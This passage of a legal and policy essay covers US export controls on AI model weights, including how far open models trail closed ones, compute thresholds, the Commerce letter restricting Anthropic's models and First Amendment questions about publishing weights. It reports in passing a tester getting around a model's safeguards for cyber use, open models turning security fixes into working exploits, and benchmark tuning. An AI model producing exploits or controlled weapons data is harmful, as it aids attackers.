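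The rules for models built on open-weight models have also become simpler. A drug company that trains an open-weight model further on its own data no longer has to calculate an allowance, and it can share the resulting model with a foreign research partner on the same terms as any other unlisted technology.

The legal position of published weights is the same as before January 2025, because section 734.7 never depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had made its promise to monitor the risks of open models only in the rule's preamble, so it had no regulation on that subject to repeal.

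The rescission does not automatically clear exports made while the rule was still in the regulations, since a company normally has to follow the regulations in force when it ships. Pillsbury puts the limitations period at five years, so the government could still bring a case over the last unlicensed exports of covered weights until November 2031. A case is unlikely unless policy changes sharply, particularly because BIS wrote in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

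## Whether open models kept trailing, 2025 and 2026

The best closed models stayed ahead of the best open ones through 2025 and 2026, as BIS had expected. Recent estimates of the gap range from about two to ten months, depending on how researchers measure it. BIS had also treated the number of training operations as a rough guide to capability, but a new open model undercut that assumption a week after the agency released the rule.

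### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers a problem. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, mainly by having the model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that succeeded. OpenAI had released a closed reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that R1 appeared 130 days after a closed model first reached its level. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

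Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 in total for the version of R1 it released in May 2025. The second figure is one twenty-fifth of BIS's threshold. That version of R1 scored 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model released three months earlier, scored 142.0 and used about eight times as many operations in training.

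The two DeepSeek estimates also suggest that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took only about 7 × 10^23 operations. The rule's allowance for private models built on open ones was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about 35 times as much.

### Chinese developers take the lead

In 2023 and 2024 the best-known open models came from Meta. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight models released between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

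The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open model yet. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put it within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, at about a third of the cost per task. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

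Some observers doubted that K3 was as good as its scores. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found it somewhat brittle and suspected "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on popular tests at the expense of other tasks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with K3's developer, but later tests on private questions gave the suspicion some support.

Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights on 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 but received substantially more reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that DeepSeek had used for R1. Maier also reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before publishing it.

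K3.1 Pro was well ahead of other open models. In Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models, it scores 46 points, and the next five score between 30 and 33. Four of those five are Chinese, and the fifth comes from the American company Thinking Machines. Amazon published a stronger American model, Ergo, on 1 December, but Raschka still puts it about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

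### Four ways to measure the gap

Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. By this method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind and Ergo was 175 days behind. The lag then grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

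Epoch AI includes those waiting periods. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open model then available with the leading closed models over time and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index. But it treated an open model as caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

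The US government estimates a longer lag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking and software engineering. Its statistical method resembles marking an exam, with models as the students and tasks as questions of varying difficulty. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months.

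CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, so its figure measures the gap between open and closed models only because the leading Chinese models happened to be open. CAISI's later evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, implies a shorter lag. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

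In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models 3 to 6 points behind the leading closed ones on the company's Intelligence Index. By mid-November the gap was much larger, though it was measured on a new version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) implies that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, which was 16 points above the open model K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still.

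### Why the figures differ

Much of that increase came from a change of tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it came from tests with private questions or answers, and the open models' gap grew from 3 points to 12. Two days before the change, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index. K3.1 Pro was 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the new version.

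CAISI also found a wider gap on a private test than on a public one. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks open developers may tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles an unfamiliar task, although they also tend to cover longer and harder work.

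Estimates of the lag can differ widely even for the same model. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release, whereas Epoch AI's 2024 study had matched it with the first version of GPT-4, which was 16 months old. The two used different tests and different standards for catching up. A trend in the gap is therefore convincing only if one researcher measured it the same way throughout, and even then the results conflict. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than R1 was.

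Hacking particularly concerned BIS, and the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind.

Like Epoch AI's 2024 study, all of these leave out models that closed developers have not released, so the true lag is probably longer. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, but those are not open models until someone publishes the weights. Unreleased models matter a great deal to a government worried about theft, because a spy can steal a model's weights before the developer announces it.

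A developer can also narrow its lag through distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder, a technology news site, thinks K3's weak hacking results lend the charge some support. Closed developers try to block answers that would help an attacker, so a company training on their models' outputs would have less to copy in hacking than in mathematics. This evidence is circumstantial, since Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. If the charge is true, it helps explain how an open model could stay close behind the closed ones without overtaking them.

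The hacking results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

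But K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Open models still trailed, as BIS had claimed, but that was now a weaker reason to think them safe because they had become useful to attackers.

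### The adjustable threshold applied to real models

If BIS had enforced the rule through the end of 2026, the rule would have covered any closed model whose training took at least 10^26 operations and at least R, the number of operations the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was probably the best open model on Epoch AI's index in December 2025. It scored 146.5 and took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train. If DeepSeek's published methods account for the result, R is at most 4.2 × 10^24. Even if the published methods omit so much that another developer would need 20 times the computation, R would still be below 10^26, and the adjustable threshold would have had no effect.

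Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.0 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Grok 4 would have needed a licence and GPT-5 would not, even though GPT-5 scored higher (150.0 to Grok 4's 147.4). Grok 4 scored barely higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, a model anyone could download, which took less than a hundredth as much computation to train.

For December 2026 the best open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. It uses 104 billion of its weights for each token. Assume that Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The usual rule of thumb then gives

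*6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25*.

If reinforcement learning took as much computation again, the total would be about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. R would still be well below 10^26, and no closed model would have fallen outside the control because of an open release.

Epoch AI's estimates do not cover the closed models of late 2026 or many earlier ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro. The table is based on the assumptions that its last three models took more than 10^26 operations to train and that the developers of all five kept the weights private. Its last column shows the result of the simpler test in the rule's preamble, which exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

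| Closed model | Training operations | Note 2, December 2025 | Note 2, December 2026 | Preamble's test, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Assumed above 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Assumed above 10^26 | Not yet released | Covered | Depends on the benchmarks |
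| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Assumed above 10^26 | Not yet released | Covered | Covered |

Fable 5 is the doubtful case in the last column. K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index that Raschka uses. But if K3.1 Pro were eight months behind closed models, as CAISI found V4 Pro was, it would only match those released around March 2026, and Fable 5 would stay under the control.

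BIS had designed the adjustable threshold for the case where open developers caught up by using more computation. In January 2025 Epoch AI likewise expected an open model to pass 10^26 operations by about November of that year. But it estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24, about a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Open models became much more capable without raising R, so xAI would still have needed a licence to export Grok 4 after Moonshot had published better models. Such a company could not have argued that R should stay at an earlier, higher value, because none of these open models had raised it above 10^26.

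The rule would still have served its main purpose of covering the strongest closed models, if training them took as much computation as the table assumes. It would have covered derived models less well. Because R never rose, the allowance for further training would have stayed at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, more than the estimated 1.9 × 10^25 used to train K3.1 Pro before reinforcement learning. A company could have trained an open model further within that allowance and exported the resulting private model without a licence under 4E091.

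Epoch AI calls its figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative", but GPT-5's status is less certain. GPT-5 would have been covered if the true number were about one and a half times the estimate. It might also have been covered if OpenAI had trained it largely on text from another unpublished model, because that model's operations might have counted too. The estimate for Grok 4 would have to be five times too high to change its status.

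R is uncertain partly because BIS did not say which date's methods to use. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's new architecture gets 2.5 times as much capability from each unit of computation. If officials had estimated R with the methods published before K3, the higher figure for K3.1 Pro would become

*2.5 × 3.7 × 10^25 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25*,

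just short of the threshold. With 40 trillion training tokens instead of 30, and reinforcement learning again doubling the total, it would be about 1.2 × 10^26. That would free closed models trained with between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but Grok 4 would still need a licence.

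## Whether the government can require a licence to publish weights

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer within hours. It restored them on 1 July, after Lutnick withdrew the order.

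Both models were closed, so the order did not affect published weights. But Lutnick had stopped the distribution of two models worldwide in one evening, without writing a regulation. If he could do the same to a developer about to post its weights, open models would be less protected from export controls than they appeared to be under the January 2025 exemption.

### The letter to Anthropic

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a general rule or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China, often as a first step towards public restrictions. It had never sent one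 this broad. This letter applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. He cited two legal authorities, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22 fits the order badly, because Lutnick restricted users from every country and identified no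 military-intelligence use.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a handful of minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

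On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He had decided that the safeguards against "diversion risks" were adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A few days later he withdrew the controls on both models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the original letter and that the law did not require a review.

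### Whether answering a prompt is an export

To treat a foreigner's use of Fable 5 in the United States as a deemed export, the government has to show a release of technology. Whether it can is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. Fable's customers receive answers but never see its weights, architecture or source code, and BIS has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Letting an Anthropic engineer work directly with the weights, however, probably is a release.

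The government could argue that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can distil the model by training its own on the answers. The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct human-readable source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The analogy is persuasive when the user is an ordinary customer, but less so when a laboratory sends millions of questions to copy the model.

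Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled. An answer needed to make a controlled item could count as technology, even though a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* develops this argument and concludes that the company offering the model is the exporter. It describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of weapon. Such an answer is not automatically exempt as published information, because only one user receives it.

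This theory could justify licences for particular answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone make. Rozenshtein also points out that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use of controlled American technology. The House apparently thought existing law did not cover such use.

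No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access.

The answer would matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Someone abroad who obtains weights receives a file, so the government could lose the argument about prompts and still control transfers of unpublished weights. A developer that wants to publish them therefore needs a different defence.

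### A licensing system without published rules

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The order expressly rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing models. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) objects that this promise means little if a developer that skips the voluntary review can face severe restrictions after release. The promise also concerned what agencies would build under the order, and did not remove the powers Lutnick used, which come from an Act of Congress.

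OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from this that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

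"Licensing" describes the effect of the new arrangement fairly, since two leading developers waited for permission to sell their best models. It is less accurate as a legal term, because an applicant for an ordinary export licence can read the review policy and knows roughly how long a decision should take. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the new arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

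An open developer could not end a dispute the way Anthropic did. According to the essay *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, Fable 5 came back with classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, and the Commerce Department had reviewed how sensitive they were. Those classifiers run on computers that Anthropic controls, but people who download a model's weights can run the model without any classifier. Khawam (2026) emphasises this loss of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The government would therefore have to intervene before publication.

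### A letter that arrives before publication

Suppose an American company plans to post a new model's weights on a public website on Monday. On the Friday before, it receives an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of the model.

The letter binds the company over the weekend because the weights are still unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR. BIS can use such a letter even for technology that is not on the control list. The company cannot send an early copy to a partner in Germany or let an Indian engineer on a work visa open the file. If many of its engineers are foreign, it may be unable to finish preparing the release.

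The company's legal position improves when it posts the weights, because section 734.7 counts posting on a public website as publishing. The weights are therefore already public when someone abroad downloads them, and a letter issued under the EAR cannot require a licence for something outside the EAR. Section 734.7 does not require permission to publish. It also lets authors send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign reviewers if they intend it to become public, which would be odd if publication itself required a licence.

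BIS could reply that sending out the weights is what makes them public, and that this sending is itself the export. The definition covers technology that "has been made available to the public", and BIS could argue that the weights do not yet meet it when the company first sends them abroad. But that reading would mainly protect people who repeat what others have already published, and it is hard to reconcile with the section's other examples, such as handing out new material at an open conference.

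The EAR's rules on encryption also help the company. Section 734.17 defines the export of controlled encryption software to include making it available online for transfer abroad, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions. BIS has no equivalent provision for other technology. If posting a file were always an export, BIS would have had little need for the encryption provision.

The company would still have to be careful before the launch, because a hosting service may copy a large file to servers in several countries in advance, and each copy sent abroad before the weights are public would be an export. The company could avoid this by keeping the file on American servers, run by people who are not foreign nationals, until noon on Monday. BIS might accuse it of evading the letter, since the EAR also forbid evasion. The company would answer that the regulations allow what it did.

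The better reading is that a letter alone cannot require a licence to publish, though no court has considered the point. A letter could still stop a release in practice. Anthropic complied within hours with an order whose legal basis many lawyers doubted. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can lead to 20 years in prison, and few directors would risk that by publishing before they had challenged the letter.

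Section 744.22 might suit an open release better than it suited Fable 5, because Anthropic can screen its customers, though imperfectly, while nobody can keep published weights from Chinese military intelligence. BIS would then have a better reason to write the letter, but published weights would still be outside the EAR. Congress never passed the ENFORCE Act, which could have given BIS clearer authority over AI systems. BIS could amend section 734.7 to require a licence to publish weights, as it has done for one kind of file.

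### Encryption code and gun files

In the 1990s the government required a licence to post encryption source code on the internet. Companies and academics objected for years, and in January 2000 BIS largely replaced the licence with a duty to notify the agency. Since 2021 people who publish source code have had to send that notice only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. They email the web address or a copy of the code to BIS and to a coordinator at the National Security Agency, and do not have to wait for an answer.

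The government still controls some gun files after they are published. In 2013 Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, posted files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department ordered him to take them down while it decided whether they were military technical data (Blackman 2020, *The Right to Code and Share Arms*). Wilson complied, but by then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times. Commerce took over responsibility for most such files in 2020, and BIS then wrote the exception in section 734.7 that keeps some of them under the EAR after publication.

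The State Department's rules for military technical data, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter than the EAR about what counts as public. They list the routes by which data can become public, such as bookshops, libraries, open conferences, and public release in any form after approval by the responsible government agency. The list does not include posting on a website as a separate route. In 2015 the department proposed to state explicitly that people need authorisation to put technical data into the public domain. It received many objections and never adopted that text, so the extent of the duty remains disputed.

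| Material | What the publisher must do first | Status once public |
|---|---|---|
| Source code with standard encryption | Nothing | Outside the EAR |
| Source code with non-standard encryption | Notify BIS and the National Security Agency | Outside the EAR |
| Files ready for a machine to make a gun | Get a licence if people abroad can download them | Still under the EAR |
| Military technical data | Get approval, in the State Department's view | Outside the ITAR if released by a listed route |
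| Model weights | Nothing | Outside the EAR |

The rule on gun files is the closest precedent for a licence to publish weights. BIS could describe the gun files by what a machine can do with them, and a similar exception for weights would need an equally workable description of the dangerous ones. A threshold based on the number of training operations would have missed every open model for which Epoch AI has estimated that number so far.

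The encryption rule requires much less than a licence. If a developer had to notify BIS before posting a very large model, officials would learn of the release but could not use the notification rule to stop it. They would need some other power to do that, probably one they could use quickly.

### What courts have decided about code

Any licence requirement for publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin nevertheless barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the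 judge was right.

The first important decision on code came in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of his encryption method. He challenged the export rule that required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely and check one another's work. It held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants had no firm deadline for a final decision, and courts could not review a refusal.

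That decision is no longer in force, though it would otherwise be a strong precedent for open developers. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, but BIS then relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place. The panel had also declined to decide whether object code can be speech.

In 2000 the Sixth Circuit considered the same rules in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas through it. It also said the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important public interest and restricts speech no more than necessary, a test called intermediate scrutiny. The judges sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the licence requirement met that test.

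The Second Circuit applied the test in 2001 to a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. It accepted that both source code and object code can carry ideas between programmers, but upheld a ban on distributing the program because Congress was concerned with what the program did. In 2024, in *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, the District of Columbia Circuit rejected a wider challenge to the same copyright law, refusing to strike down the ban as a prior restraint in all its applications. A developer challenging a rule on weights would probably do better to contest its use against one model than to ask a court to void the whole rule.

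Courts set little precedent on the gun files for most of a decade. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the State Department's restrictions while Defense Distributed's lawsuit continued, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. The company then settled with the State Department, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence.

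Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's law and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026) wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that not all code is speech, and that anyone who invokes the First Amendment must show that the restricted use of the code involves communicating ideas. The court compared purely functional code to a car engine, and technical files to navigation charts, which convey information but serve as tools. It also thought that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment.

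The court could not tell whether the First Amendment protects the gun files, because the company had refused to add details to its complaint about what each file was and how people used it. Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey first chose not to respond, but filed a response on 25 November after the Court requested one. By 2 December the justices had not said whether they would take the case, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

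Three appeals courts have held that the First Amendment covers at least some code, but they disagree about when it does. No court has decided whether it covers model weights, or whether the government may require a licence to publish them. Related questions about AI are only beginning to reach the appeals courts. For example, xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Lawfare reported that in March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law but thought xAI might eventually win.

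### Whether weights are speech

The simplest argument against First Amendment protection for weights is that they serve mainly as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts them with source code, which programmers write partly for one another to read. Nobody writes weights one by one, and a person can learn little by reading them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

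By contrast, an essay in Lawfare argues that a language model has a claim to be pure speech because it is a model of expressive activity, made from human writing and used to produce more of it. If a court agreed, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The difficulty is that a company may express something through the text a model produces, but it does not follow that publishing the weights is also speech.

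Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes a First Amendment defense of models' outputs rather than their weights. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. Opponents reply that a chatbot's answers are not messages from one person to another. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of a chatbot's opinion on the best Beatle, which its developer and user may both reject. But the essay does not claim that weights and outputs raise no First Amendment issues.

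Salib's middle position may be the most useful one for open weights. He argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, but that the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, when the government regulates listening or tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. Courts have long recognised that restricting the materials used for speech can endanger speech itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use, though ink and paper are not speech. People write, translate and do research with open models, so a ban on publishing the weights could burden their speech even if the file expresses nothing.

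The Third Circuit's test would probably produce different answers for different releases. A university team might publish a small model's weights so that others can check its findings about how the model stores facts. The weights would then be part of a scientific exchange, much like Bernstein's code. A company that releases a trillion-weight model for businesses to run has a weaker claim, because most recipients want to use the model rather than study it. The company could point to researchers who study large models in the same way, but it would have to prove this use in court.

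If weights have some protection, the outcome would depend on the government's evidence. A rule aimed at a model's ability to attack computer systems may well face only intermediate scrutiny, as the restriction on the DVD program did. The government would then have to show that the licence requirement prevents real harm. That would be difficult for an American model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can already download. The government's case would be stronger for a model with a dangerous ability that no published model has.

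The government's classification of weights might also be awkward for its First Amendment defence. BIS controlled weights under the Export Control Reform Act by classifying them as technology, which the EAR define as a kind of information. To argue that the First Amendment does not apply, the government would want to describe weights as a machine. The two positions are compatible, because the Third Circuit held that information is not always speech, but an opposing lawyer would certainly quote the classification against the government.

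### Vagle's proposal for a licence with safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Without them, the government could lose the whole system if a court ruled that weights are protected, perhaps just when a dangerous model is about to be released.

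The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The board also had to prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to rule promptly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* sets out similar safeguards for licensing AI models: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government. The Supreme Court has required less of permit schemes that don't depend on content, such as those for events in public parks, but officials still need definite standards and courts must be able to review their decisions.

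Ordinary export licensing does not meet the *Freedman* standard. BIS has up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, and under a presumption of denial the applicant has to show why it should get a licence. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of judicial review, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. The June letter gave Anthropic no standard to meet and applied "until further notice". The *Bernstein* panel objected to much the same features in 1999.

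If Congress adopted a scheme with the *Freedman* protections, a developer would tell the government on 1 March that it planned to publish, and supply the weights and its test results. Officials might have 30 days to compare the model with published criteria, such as whether it can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack without expert help. To stop the release, they would have to ask a judge for an order within that time and prove that the model met the criteria. If they did nothing, the developer could publish on 31 March.

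Such a scheme would be harder to run than film censorship. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take longer than watching a film, and the government would want to keep some of its evidence secret, so the judge would need a closed hearing and technical help. The effects of mistakes would also be more lopsided, because a developer wrongly refused a licence can still publish months later, but no ruling can recall copies of a dangerous model released because the government missed its deadline. Congress could let a judge briefly extend the deadline when testing is unfinished, but without a firm limit on extensions, the scheme would bring back the indefinite delay that the *Freedman* rules exist to prevent.

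## Proposals since the rescission, and where each would act

When BIS removed the control on closed weights in November 2026, it did not add one for open weights. By then, officials, lawmakers, companies and scholars had proposed many other ways to deal with open models, from limiting the chips that developers train on to banning Chinese models in the United States. Some would act before a model exists, and others only after anyone can download it.

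Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that people cannot easily avoid and that the government can reach. Assembling thousands of advanced chips is a better chokepoint than copying a published file, which anyone can do at home without permission. A rule that binds only American developers would not cover most of the leading open models, which are Chinese.

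### Before training: chips and rented computing

The United States bars sales of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies, but until November 2026 American law let those companies rent the same chips in other countries. Early that month, while this was still legal, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was looking for chips in European data centres.

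Two weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted it. The new section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

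Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips*.

At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 training operations a second. They would need about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, and almost four years for Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the rough estimate of 3.7 × 10^25. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on rented chips without the supplier needing a licence, but training one like K3.1 Pro this way would take too long to be useful.

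Splitting the work among several smaller rentals would not help much. BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to share work as a single system, and a large training run usually needs such links. Answering users' questions is easier to divide, because each question can go to a different data centre.

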